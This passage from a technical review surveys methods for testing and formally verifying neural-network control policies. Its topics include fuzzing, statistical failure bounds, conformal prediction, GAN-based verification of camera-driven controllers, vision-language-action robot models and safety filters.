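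The method needs a simulator that lets the program choose the chance events. This makes failures repeatable if the policy is deterministic and nothing else in the simulator is random, because the same choices then produce the same run.

### When runs do not repeat

Without that control, a tester may see a crash once and never again. Consider a policy that crashes in 1% of runs from every start. Running it once from each of 1,000 starts gives about ten crashes. If the tester reruns those ten starts, there is a 90% chance that none of them crashes. Concentrating a search on them gains nothing, because they are no more likely to crash than the others.

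Luck also distorts the measurements that guide a search. Suppose the total reward varies randomly between runs from the same start, with a standard deviation of 10. Two such runs differ by about 11.3 on average. If MDPFuzz divides this difference by an alteration of size 0.1, it gets a sensitivity of about 113 for a start whose true sensitivity is zero, and the error grows as the alteration shrinks.

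Fixing the random seed makes an environment deterministic only if the seed controls all the randomness in it. Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the seed for BipedalWalker and Lunar Lander, but found no way to control all the randomness in CARLA, where other vehicles take random directions at junctions. In Lunar Lander, the seed also determined the landscape, so every test used the same terrain and only the initial push on the spacecraft varied.

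Two policies can face different events even when the simulator starts from the same seed. If the simulator takes all its random numbers from one list, and one policy drives through an extra junction that uses a number, every later event shifts one number down the list. Giving each vehicle or type of event its own list prevents this.

To measure how serious a failure is, the tester can rerun the suspect start with many new seeds and report the failure rate. If 20 of 100 new runs fail, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%. The original crash shouldn't be counted, because it is why the tester chose that start. Running every start 100 times would take 100 times as much computation as running each once, so a tester might use a few runs per start during the search and do 100 only for the worst candidates.

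### Crashes that no policy could avoid

A high failure rate from one start doesn't show that the policy is at fault, because the task may be impossible from there. Testers that look for inconsistent outputs instead of crashes avoid this difficulty, but an inconsistent output is weak evidence of danger. Pang and colleagues forced a car's steering fully left or right in some of the 100 frames of a ten-second drive. One forced frame never caused a collision in 1,000 runs, and forcing half of the frames caused one in only 11.5% of runs.

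MDPFuzz counts crashes but aims to test only from initial states where a good policy could avoid them. In CARLA, the tested car begins at rest and the simulator keeps other vehicles from hitting it, so the car can always stay safe by not moving. A safe option is harder to guarantee when the car starts at motorway speed.

Mazouni and colleagues explain that Steinmetz and colleagues' tester uses planning heuristics to judge whether a better policy could exist, without having to build one. Suppose a policy delivers a parcel in 14 moves. A plan with nine moves would prove that the policy has a bug, and a proof that every plan needs at least 14 would show that 14 is the best possible. If the tool can show only that every plan needs at least eight moves, and finds no plan shorter than 14, it cannot tell whether the policy has a bug.

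This comparison works only with deterministic dynamics. In a random environment with known probabilities, a tester could compare failure rates instead. In the sliding-robot example from the previous section, a policy that stops 1 m from the wall crashes in 9.1% of runs that start 10 m away, while a policy that stops at 2 m never crashes. If stopping at 2 m also counts as success, the first policy is at fault, even in runs where the robot happens not to slide. A tester who has only a simulator must estimate both rates from runs. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 10% and 5% requires about 430 runs of each policy.

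### Making the task easier

Eniser and colleagues' approach can reveal a bug by simplifying a task that the policy has already solved. For example, a car starts at 20 m/s and can see 30 m ahead. Its policy accelerates at 2 m/s² when the road looks clear and brakes at 8 m/s² when something blocks it. A parked van narrows the road after 40 m, so the car slows to 10 m/s to pass it. A barrier blocks the road after 150 m.

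| | With the van | Without the van |
|---|---|---|
| Speed when the barrier comes into view | 20.5 m/s | 29.7 m/s |
| Distance needed to stop | 26 m | 55 m |
| Result | Stops 4 m before the barrier | Hits the barrier at 20 m/s |

Removing the van can't make a collision harder to avoid, because a driver could slow down as if it were still there. The crash is therefore due to a bug in the policy, and the tester has shown this without weights, equations or a second policy. But this method finds the bug only if someone thinks of removing the van.

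Comparing single runs can produce false reports by chance. A policy that fails in 10% of runs on both roads has a 9% chance of passing one run with the van and failing one without it, so 1,000 such pairs would produce about 90 false reports. Comparing failure rates also solves this problem. The best achievable failure rate on the easier road can't be higher than on the harder one. If the policy fails more often on the easier road, the reported bug is real because some other policy must do better there.

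The tester currently accepts only one invariant, and adding a second could break the argument. For example, moving the lead car further ahead makes it easier to keep a safe distance but harder to stay within 100 m of that car, so a failure of the second invariant after this change wouldn't show a bug. The simplification must not make any invariant harder to satisfy.

For a timed rule, the task must also include the time already used. Suppose a car must brake within 20 steps of a warning, and two situations differ only in that the warning sounded 15 steps ago in the first and five steps ago in the second. The second is easier, because any braking that meets the first deadline also meets the second. A policy that meets the deadline in the first but misses it in the second has a bug, perhaps because it delays when it has more time. This pair of tests is useful only if the policy can observe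 the time since the warning.

### Testing close to the point of no return

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022) avoid impossible tests by solving the task first. Their program searches forwards from the start without using the policy, backtracking whenever it reaches an unsafe state, until it finds a run that reaches the goal. They call a state on this run a boundary state if another action from it led to a dead end. In the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, their case study, a boundary state might be the last moment to jump over a pit.

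The tester replays the successful run up to a boundary state, or to a state a few steps before or after it, and then hands control to the policy. The original run reached the goal from that state, so the policy could have survived too. Another kind of test forces every combination of actions near the boundary. With six actions, combinations of two give 36 tests per boundary state. However, a forced action may itself make failure unavoidable.

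Random events complicate both the search and the replay. The program repeats each action to find its possible outcomes. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, it needs this many tries:

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 and c = 90%, this gives 22 tries. But the formula covers only one outcome of one action. If an action has ten equally likely outcomes, 22 tries will show all ten only about 30% of the time.

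Small random effects add up during the replay. If each action has a 1% chance of an unexpected result, a replay of 50 actions goes as planned only about 60% of the time. Tappler and colleagues run each test several times and average the results, but Mazouni and colleagues still consider the method difficult to apply to stochastic environments. Testing also can't start until the search has solved the task, which may be as hard as training the policy.

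### What a series of successful runs can establish

When no test fails, the tester can calculate how high the failure rate might still be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

For 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. This is Tappler and colleagues' formula used in reverse, since a failure with a probability of 0.1% takes 2,995 tries to appear with 95% confidence. A few failures raise the bound:

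| Failures seen | Upper bound after 100 runs | Upper bound after 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 0.26% |

The runs must be independent random samples of the conditions the bound is supposed to cover. If a tester does 100 runs on each of 30 road layouts, the 3,000 runs provide only 30 independent samples of layouts. Even if none of those layouts causes trouble, up to 9.5% of all layouts still might. Tests chosen by a fuzzer don't provide a bound because they aren't random samples. Tests that the owner has already used to retrain the policy don't provide one either.

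This approach quickly becomes impractical as failures get rarer. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails takes about three million runs without a failure. At five seconds each, that is 174 days of simulated driving.

If the tester knows which events cause the failures, importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the lead driver brakes hard in one run in 10,000, and the tester makes this happen in one run in ten instead. Each run with hard braking then counts as a thousandth of a run. If 100 of 1,000 runs include hard braking and 20 of those crash, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or two in 100,000. The tester would probably still miss failures with a different cause, because this method doesn't make them more common.

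A correct bound can mislead when conditions change. Suppose a car fails in 5% of runs in rain and 0.01% in dry weather, and 1% of the test runs are in rain. The overall failure rate is 0.06%, so 3,000 runs have about a one in six chance of producing no failures. If none fail, the resulting bound of 0.1% is correct for the tested mix of weather. If the owner then uses the car where it rains half the time, the failure rate rises to 2.5%, which is 25 times the bound. Separate bounds for each condition would have shown the risk, because the test included only about 30 runs in rain, and 30 runs without a failure can only bound the failure rate there at 9.5%.

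### Scoring runs against timed rules

Sakano and colleagues designed ROVER for a regulator who can observe a robot but can't inspect its software. The regulator writes timed rules in Signal Temporal Logic and scores each recorded run by its robustness, the margin by which the run meets or breaks a rule. For each rule, ROVER reports the share of runs that pass, the average score, the worst score and the average score of the failing runs. The designer uses these figures to change the reward and retrain the policy.

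The method was tried on a policy for the racing game *Super Mario Kart* and on one that steers a simulated TurtleBot3 to a goal. The table gives the share of runs that met each rule, based on 100 runs of each racing policy and a similar evaluation of the robot.

| Rule | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Kart: return to the track within 60 steps of leaving it | 8% | 99% |
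| Kart: don't accelerate until a sharp turn has levelled out | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: turn gently again within 50 steps of a sharp turn | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: move away from a nearby obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

Sakano and colleagues report an average gain of 43.8%, but these figures give an average of 39.5 percentage points. The difference comes from the rule about the robot's sharp turns, for which they report a gain of 53% although the rates differ by 27 points. They also report a 27% improvement for the physical robot, but their account of that trial describes a smoother path and gives no pass rates.

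Some of the gain may come from longer training. The original robot policy was deliberately undertrained, with 500 episodes, and retraining added a few hundred more. Sakano and colleagues compared the new policies only with the original ones, so their results can't separate the effect of the regulator's feedback from that of the extra training. The evidence for better behaviour is strongest for the rule about returning to the track, where the pass rate rose by 91 percentage points. The eight-point rise for the rule about accelerating after turns is only about twice its standard error.

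The track rule also shows how ROVER can overlook a rare, severe failure. One run in 100 still broke the rule after retraining, and its score of −19 was as bad as the worst score before. ROVER recommends a closer look at unusual cases when the worst score is far below the average score of the failing runs. With only one failing run, the two numbers are the same, so this check can't flag the failure.

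By the calculation above, one failure in 100 runs gives an upper bound of 4.7% on the failure rate. The racing runs all used the same track and conditions and differed only in the policy's random choices, so the bound wouldn't apply to another track.

### From scores to a guarantee for the next run

Conformal prediction uses such scores to give a guarantee about a new run. Suppose an engineer records 999 runs and ranks them by margin, meaning how far each stayed above the required distance. If the 50th lowest margin is 1.2 m, a new run under the same conditions has at least a 95% chance of a margin of 1.2 m or more.

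The reasoning needs no model of the policy or the environment. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the 999 old ones in advance, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the runs are ranked by margin. Its margin is lower than the 50th lowest of the old ones only if it takes one of the bottom 50 places, so the probability of this is 5%. The margin can come from a timed rule, so the method also works for temporal requirements.

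This percentage differs from the bound on a failure rate. If all of 3,000 runs pass, the same ranking argument gives the next run at most a 1 in 3,001 chance, or about 0.03%, of scoring below the worst of them, while the earlier bound for 3,000 runs was 0.1%. The conformal figure of 0.03% is an average over all the sets of 3,000 runs the engineer might have recorded, including those in which a run failed. The 0.1% bound applies to the policy's failure rate, and a bound calculated this way would be correct for at least 95% of such sets. An engineer who wants a limit on this policy's failure rate should use the 0.1% bound.

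The conformal guarantee also averages over starting points, so it can hold even if the policy always fails from a few of them. If the conditions change by a known amount, the engineer can adjust the result. If no kind of run becomes more than three times as likely, a failure probability of at most 5% becomes at most 15%. In the rain example, wet runs became 50 times as likely, so a limit of 0.1% would become 5%.

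An owner who has the policy's weights but only a simulator of the environment can use the same ranking argument. The owner fits simple equations to the simulator, runs both 999 times from the same random starts, and records the largest difference in position during each run. Suppose the 50th largest difference is 0.3 m. A reachability tool then computes every position the policy can reach under the simple equations, and the owner widens each computed set by 0.3 m. If the widened sets stay clear of every obstacle, a new run in the simulator has at least a 95% chance of avoiding a collision. The owner no longer needs a limit on how fast the model's error can change, but has to assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones.

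## Policies that act from camera images, and very large robot policies

The car's equations of motion account for all five numbers that the cruise-control network receives, but not for the hundreds or thousands of pixel values that a camera-based policy receives.

In a widely studied example, an aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 m/s while a network steers it using images from a camera on the right wing. The aircraft's state consists of two numbers, its distance from the centre line and its heading error. The image also depends on the light, the skid marks and how far along the runway the aircraft is, so the same state can produce many images.

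Giving each pixel a range of values doesn't solve this. If a white line can fall on either of two neighbouring pixels, separate ranges for the two pixels also allow two lines or none. Geometric camera models can calculate where the edges of simple objects appear, but Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that these models don't apply to complex scenes. Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a car 5 metres ahead. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) presents a narrower method that bounds each pixel under stated movements of objects in the scene, then carries those bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. The resulting proof doesn't cover other changes to the image, such as rain on the lens.

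### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the taxiing aircraft's camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. This one takes the two state variables and two latent variables, which are extra numbers that account for differences between images of the same state. The method has four steps:

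1. Collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from the same 200 m of one runway, and shrink each to 8 × 16 grey pixels.
2. Train the generator on them, then train a simpler network to imitate it, because most verifiers accept only plain layers with ReLU neurons or similar.
3. Join the generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.
4. Divide the states into 128 × 128 cells, find the smallest and largest steering angle the controller could choose in each cell, and work out which cells the aircraft could enter next.

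There are 16,384 cells. Splitting each of the 128 pixels just once would have produced about 3 × 10³⁸ pieces.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The runway cells not covered by this guarantee are near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region near the centre line. The set stops changing after 16 seconds, so this result holds indefinitely.

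Much of the computed region was over-approximation, because the method treats the state and the steering angle within a cell as independent. When Cai and colleagues reran the method, the final region had 661 cells. Keeping the link between state and steering reduced this to 383, and joining two control periods into one larger network reduced it to 240.

### Faster control, weaker proofs

The taxiing controller in these studies acts once a second. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, examined what happens when it acts more often, which normally improves control:

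| Control frequency | Share of cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous, with their new method | 84% |

The fall comes from rounding to whole cells, each about 17 cm wide. At a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft drifts sideways by less than 1 cm in each 0.01-second step, but whenever the computed set crosses a cell boundary, the tool has to include the whole next cell. After 20 steps, the aircraft has drifted by about one cell, while the computed set may have spread by 20 cells, or 3.4 m.

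The new method replaces the network in each cell with a linear function of the state, plus a margin for error, so that a reachability tool can follow the aircraft continuously. But the researchers estimated the margin by comparing the linear function with the network, so a network verifier still had to confirm that the network stays inside it. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and nnenum couldn't confirm or refute this for about 80% of the cells, even when α,β-CROWN had 12 hours per query. In a few of the other cells, the network's output was outside the margin by about 5%. With all the margins widened by 10%, 83% of the cells were still safe, but most of those margins remained unconfirmed too. The 84% result therefore hasn't yet been proven for the network itself, only for the linear functions.

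ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues planned to submit these queries to VNN-COMP, and the LinearizeNN benchmark has the same form. It is encouraging that the tools succeeded on that benchmark in 2026, but the benchmark has only 60 instances, while the full problem has 16,384 cells.

### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder example, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. A network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image, and a second network chooses how hard to brake, 20 times a second. The state is the distance (up to 60 m) and the speed (up to 30 m/s), divided into 100 × 100 cells.

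Analysing one control period at a time proved no cells safe, even for a car that was almost stationary and far from the obstacle. Such a car moves at most 1.5 cm per period, but the cells are 60 cm long, so the computed set advanced one cell at a time until it reached the obstacle. Analysing three periods together proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settled all of those. Its procedure first simulates runs to find crashes, then follows the remaining cells forwards. Where the forward sets become too wide, it also works backwards from the collision to show that the car can't reach a crash from those sets in the time left. The backward step settled 3,774 cells.

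| Analysis | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, grey images | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, grey images | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour images | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

An owner can learn little about the policy from most of the unsafe cells. At full braking the car decelerates at 7.9 m/s², so it needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. Almost a third of the states lead to a crash under any policy.

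The colour version needed a different generator because the verification problem with the published GAN didn't fit in the memory of an H100, a large data-centre GPU. Akinwande and colleagues trained a much smaller one, with 29,000 parameters instead of 3.86 million, and it reproduced unseen images more faithfully. Its latent variables are physical quantities, such as the lighting, that can change freely within stated ranges at every step, so a proof covers even light that flickers 20 times a second. Nearly all the undecided cells are ones the researchers hadn't yet analysed.

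They also replaced the network that reads the distance. The published one uses attention, a type of layer in which each part of the image can affect how the network treats every other part, and verifiers bound such layers poorly. The table shows how many cells the procedure proved safe in about 10 GPU-hours with each network:

| Network that reads the distance | Parameters | Cells proved | Average error |
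|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Published attention network | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

An owner who chose the network that is easiest to verify would get distance readings with more than twice the error.

### When the generator misses real images

A proof for the taxiing aircraft covers every starting state in a cell and, at every step, every image the generator can produce there. It doesn't extend to the real camera. Katz and colleagues also excluded some of the generator's own images, because latent values near the limits often produced odd marks. They narrowed the range of each latent variable from ±1 to ±0.8, which keeps 64% of the combinations.

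To find out how much the generator misses, they calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 could mean that one pixel has changed from white to black, or that all 128 pixels are wrong by about 9%. This measure can show that a generator has failed to learn part of the runway, as one of theirs had, but not what happens at night or in rain if the training images include neither.

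The proof can still hold for a real image that the generator cannot produce. It uses only the range of steering angles found for each cell, so it holds if the controller's response to the real image falls within that range. Suppose the aircraft is 2 m to one side of the centre line, and the generated images lead to estimates between 1.8 and 2.2 m. A real image that leads to an estimate of 2.1 m doesn't affect the proof. If a skid mark makes the controller estimate that the aircraft is 1 m to the other side, the controller steers away from the centre line, and the proof no longer applies.

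Similar pixels don't guarantee similar actions. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with and without a penalty for images that change the controller's action. In MountainCar, a simulation in which a car has to climb a hill, the penalty made the images slightly less accurate but cut the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018. The gap between runs with generated images and runs with the original images fell from 3.05% to 0.07% of the state range. In a braking example, the gap was still 4.45%. These figures are averages over test runs, so they don't bound the error in any particular run.

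Geng and colleagues removed the latent variables, so their generator produces one image per state. They argue that latent variables without a physical meaning force the verifier to consider far more images than the camera would produce. Akinwande and colleagues object that a generator without them leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard. Both points are fair, and the choice depends on the scene. In a simple simulator such as CartPole, the state determines the image, so one per state is enough, but outdoors one image per state can't capture changes in the weather. The proofs by Geng and colleagues also cover only 20 steps, which is 0.4 seconds in CartPole, and left 8% of the starting states there undecided.

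No formal guarantee connects any of these generators to a real camera, as Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge about their own. Trials with real hardware can reveal a mismatch. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes policies trained with the help of a GAN, including one for lane following that the researchers tried both physically and in simulation. But the method produces new policies, so it doesn't help check existing ones.

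### Robot policies with billions of parameters

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and returns robot movements. OpenVLA, released in 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, and π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has about 3.3 billion. Anyone can download the weights of both. Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics in 2025 without releasing its weights, so an outsider can at most query it.

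OpenVLA has about 4,000 times as many parameters as the attention network in the braking example, where verification proved ten cells in 10 GPU-hours. Each OpenVLA image has about 150,000 values, compared with 3,072 for the braking car's colour images. The ARCH-COMP networks are even smaller than the braking network, and the proofs for VNN-COMP's largest image classifier cover only single calls to the network.

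Better algorithms and more computing power could reduce these gaps, but other obstacles would remain even if a VLA were as small as the cruise controller.

**Sampled actions.** Some VLAs represent a movement as a series of tokens and assign every possible token a nonzero probability. If the robot samples tokens from these probabilities, a worst-case verifier must account for every movement the robot can make, so it will report a violation for almost any requirement. Always picking the most probable token removes the randomness, but the proof then applies only to robots that choose tokens this way.

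Other models, including π0, start from random numbers and refine them into a movement over several passes through the network. A verifier could treat those numbers like the latent variables of an image generator and give each one a range. Suppose a model draws 350 numbers from a normal distribution, one for each of seven joints in each of 50 future movements. If the proof covers values within four standard deviations of the mean, at least one number will fall outside that range in about 2.2% of calls to the model, and in about 20% of runs with ten calls. A wider range reduces this risk but makes the bounds looser.

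**Memory.** A VLA may plan many movements at once and carry out several before it processes a new image. The robot's next movement can therefore depend on an old image, and the rest of the plan becomes part of the state. In the example above, this could add up to 350 numbers to the state, which has only two in the taxiing and braking examples. If someone moves the cup in the meantime, the robot continues with its old plan. In models that output movements as tokens, each token also depends on the ones before it, and a single movement takes several calls to the model.

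The instruction is an input in ordinary language, and there is no natural range of values around a sentence. The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, shows one way to verify small text classifiers. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier checks that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The box contains points that no sentence produces, and a rewording that the designers didn't think of may lie outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, which is the part that contains most of the parameters in a VLA.

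The requirement may also be in ordinary language. To check "put the cup down gently", someone has to decide what counts as the cup, when it is down, and how much force is gentle. A simulator can then measure the force, but the definition may not match what the person who gave the instruction meant. The earlier examples don't have this problem, because "on the runway" is already a condition on one number.

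### Testing very large policies

Testing avoids most of these obstacles. *VLATest* (2024) presents a fuzzer that generates new scenes for simulated robot arms, using ten operators that each change a different aspect of the scene. The study tested seven vision-language-action models (VLAs) on four manipulation tasks, generating 18,604 scenes and using more than 580 GPU-hours, or about two GPU-minutes per scene.

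At that scale a tester can compare models and see which changes cause failures. As with MDPFuzz, though, the share of tests that fail isn't the model's failure rate in a kitchen or a warehouse. The images also come from a simulator, so the result depends, as with the taxiing generator, on how well they match those from a real camera. A model that learned from photographs may fail because the simulated cup looks unusual, or succeed because the simulated lighting never produces glare.

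Tests on a physical robot remove this doubt but take much more work, because someone has to put the objects back after each run. If a robot succeeds in all of 20 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Getting the same bound separately for each of ten instructions would take 200 trials. ROVER can score either kind of test against timed rules, whatever the size of the model.

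### Safety filters and backup controllers

An owner who can't verify a large policy can put a small, verified program called a safety filter between it and the robot. The filter checks each movement the policy proposes and blocks it if the robot could no longer stay safe afterwards. A backup controller then takes over, usually to bring the robot to a stop.

Suppose a robot arm must never enter a zone where people work. It moves towards the zone at 1 m/s, can decelerate at 2 m/s², and receives a new command every 0.1 s. It needs 25 cm to stop and covers 10 cm before the next check, so the filter lets it continue only if the zone is at least 35 cm away. If the zone is 36 cm away, the arm moves to 26 cm, the filter blocks the next command, and the arm stops 1 cm from the zone.

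The proof covers the arm, the filter and the backup controller together. It holds for any policy, including one that the owner can only query online or that chooses its movements at random. It establishes nothing about the original policy, which might steer the arm toward the zone every time. The arm would then be safe but useless. A record of how often the filter intervenes shows whether this is happening.

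The filter also needs reliable measurements. An arm can measure its own joint angles, so keeping it out of a fixed zone requires no camera. If the zone moves with a person's hand, and a camera locates the hand to within 5 cm, the filter must stop the arm at 40 cm instead of 35 cm. The camera's error must never exceed that 5 cm. The average errors of 0.17 and 0.38 m in the braking example can't be used this way, because individual errors may be much larger.

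Some tasks have no simple backup. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but a robot that stops while pouring boiling water may cause the accident that the filter should prevent. A filter can also enforce only requirements that someone can express as conditions on measured quantities. It can limit an arm's speed and force, but it can't detect whether the robot has picked up the wrong medicine.

### Smaller copies of a policy

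The owner could also train a small network to imitate the large policy, a process called distillation, and verify the copy. If the robot runs the copy, the proof applies in full. The copy may perform worse, and if it learned only one task, it cannot follow other instructions.

If the robot still runs the large policy, a proof about the distilled copy applies to the large policy only if there is a limit on how far apart their actions can be for every possible input. Establishing that limit requires bounding the large network, which distillation was supposed to avoid. Tests can measure how often the two policies agree, but rare disagreements add up over a run. If they choose different actions in one step out of 1,000, independently of the other steps, they will differ at least once in 39% of 500-step runs. After that, the robot may be in a state that the copy would never have reached.

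Distillation worked in the taxiing study, although it was applied to the image generator. Katz and colleagues trained the simpler generator, with 232,000 parameters, to imitate the original, which has 2.76 million. Akinwande and colleagues later found that the two match unseen images about equally well. Those images had 128 grey pixels and showed one runway. VLAs must handle a far wider range of scenes, so this result is weak evidence of how well a small copy of a VLA would work.

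### Restricting the operating conditions

A guarantee obtained with a filter or a copy does not apply to the original policy. An owner who wants a guarantee about the policy itself can limit where and how it runs. For a VLA, this could mean a fixed list of instructions, a fixed camera and known objects on an otherwise empty table. A fixed instruction becomes a constant input, so there is no need to cover every rewording. The network is still just as large, and the verifier still has to bound its outputs over a range of images, so these restrictions make testing more informative before they make a proof possible.

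Any resulting claim holds only under its stated conditions, so something has to detect when they no longer apply. This is easier if the limits have a physical meaning. If a proof covers a range of lighting, a light sensor can warn the operator when the room gets too dark, but no sensor can measure whether the current scene falls within a range of GAN latent values such as −0.8 to 0.8.
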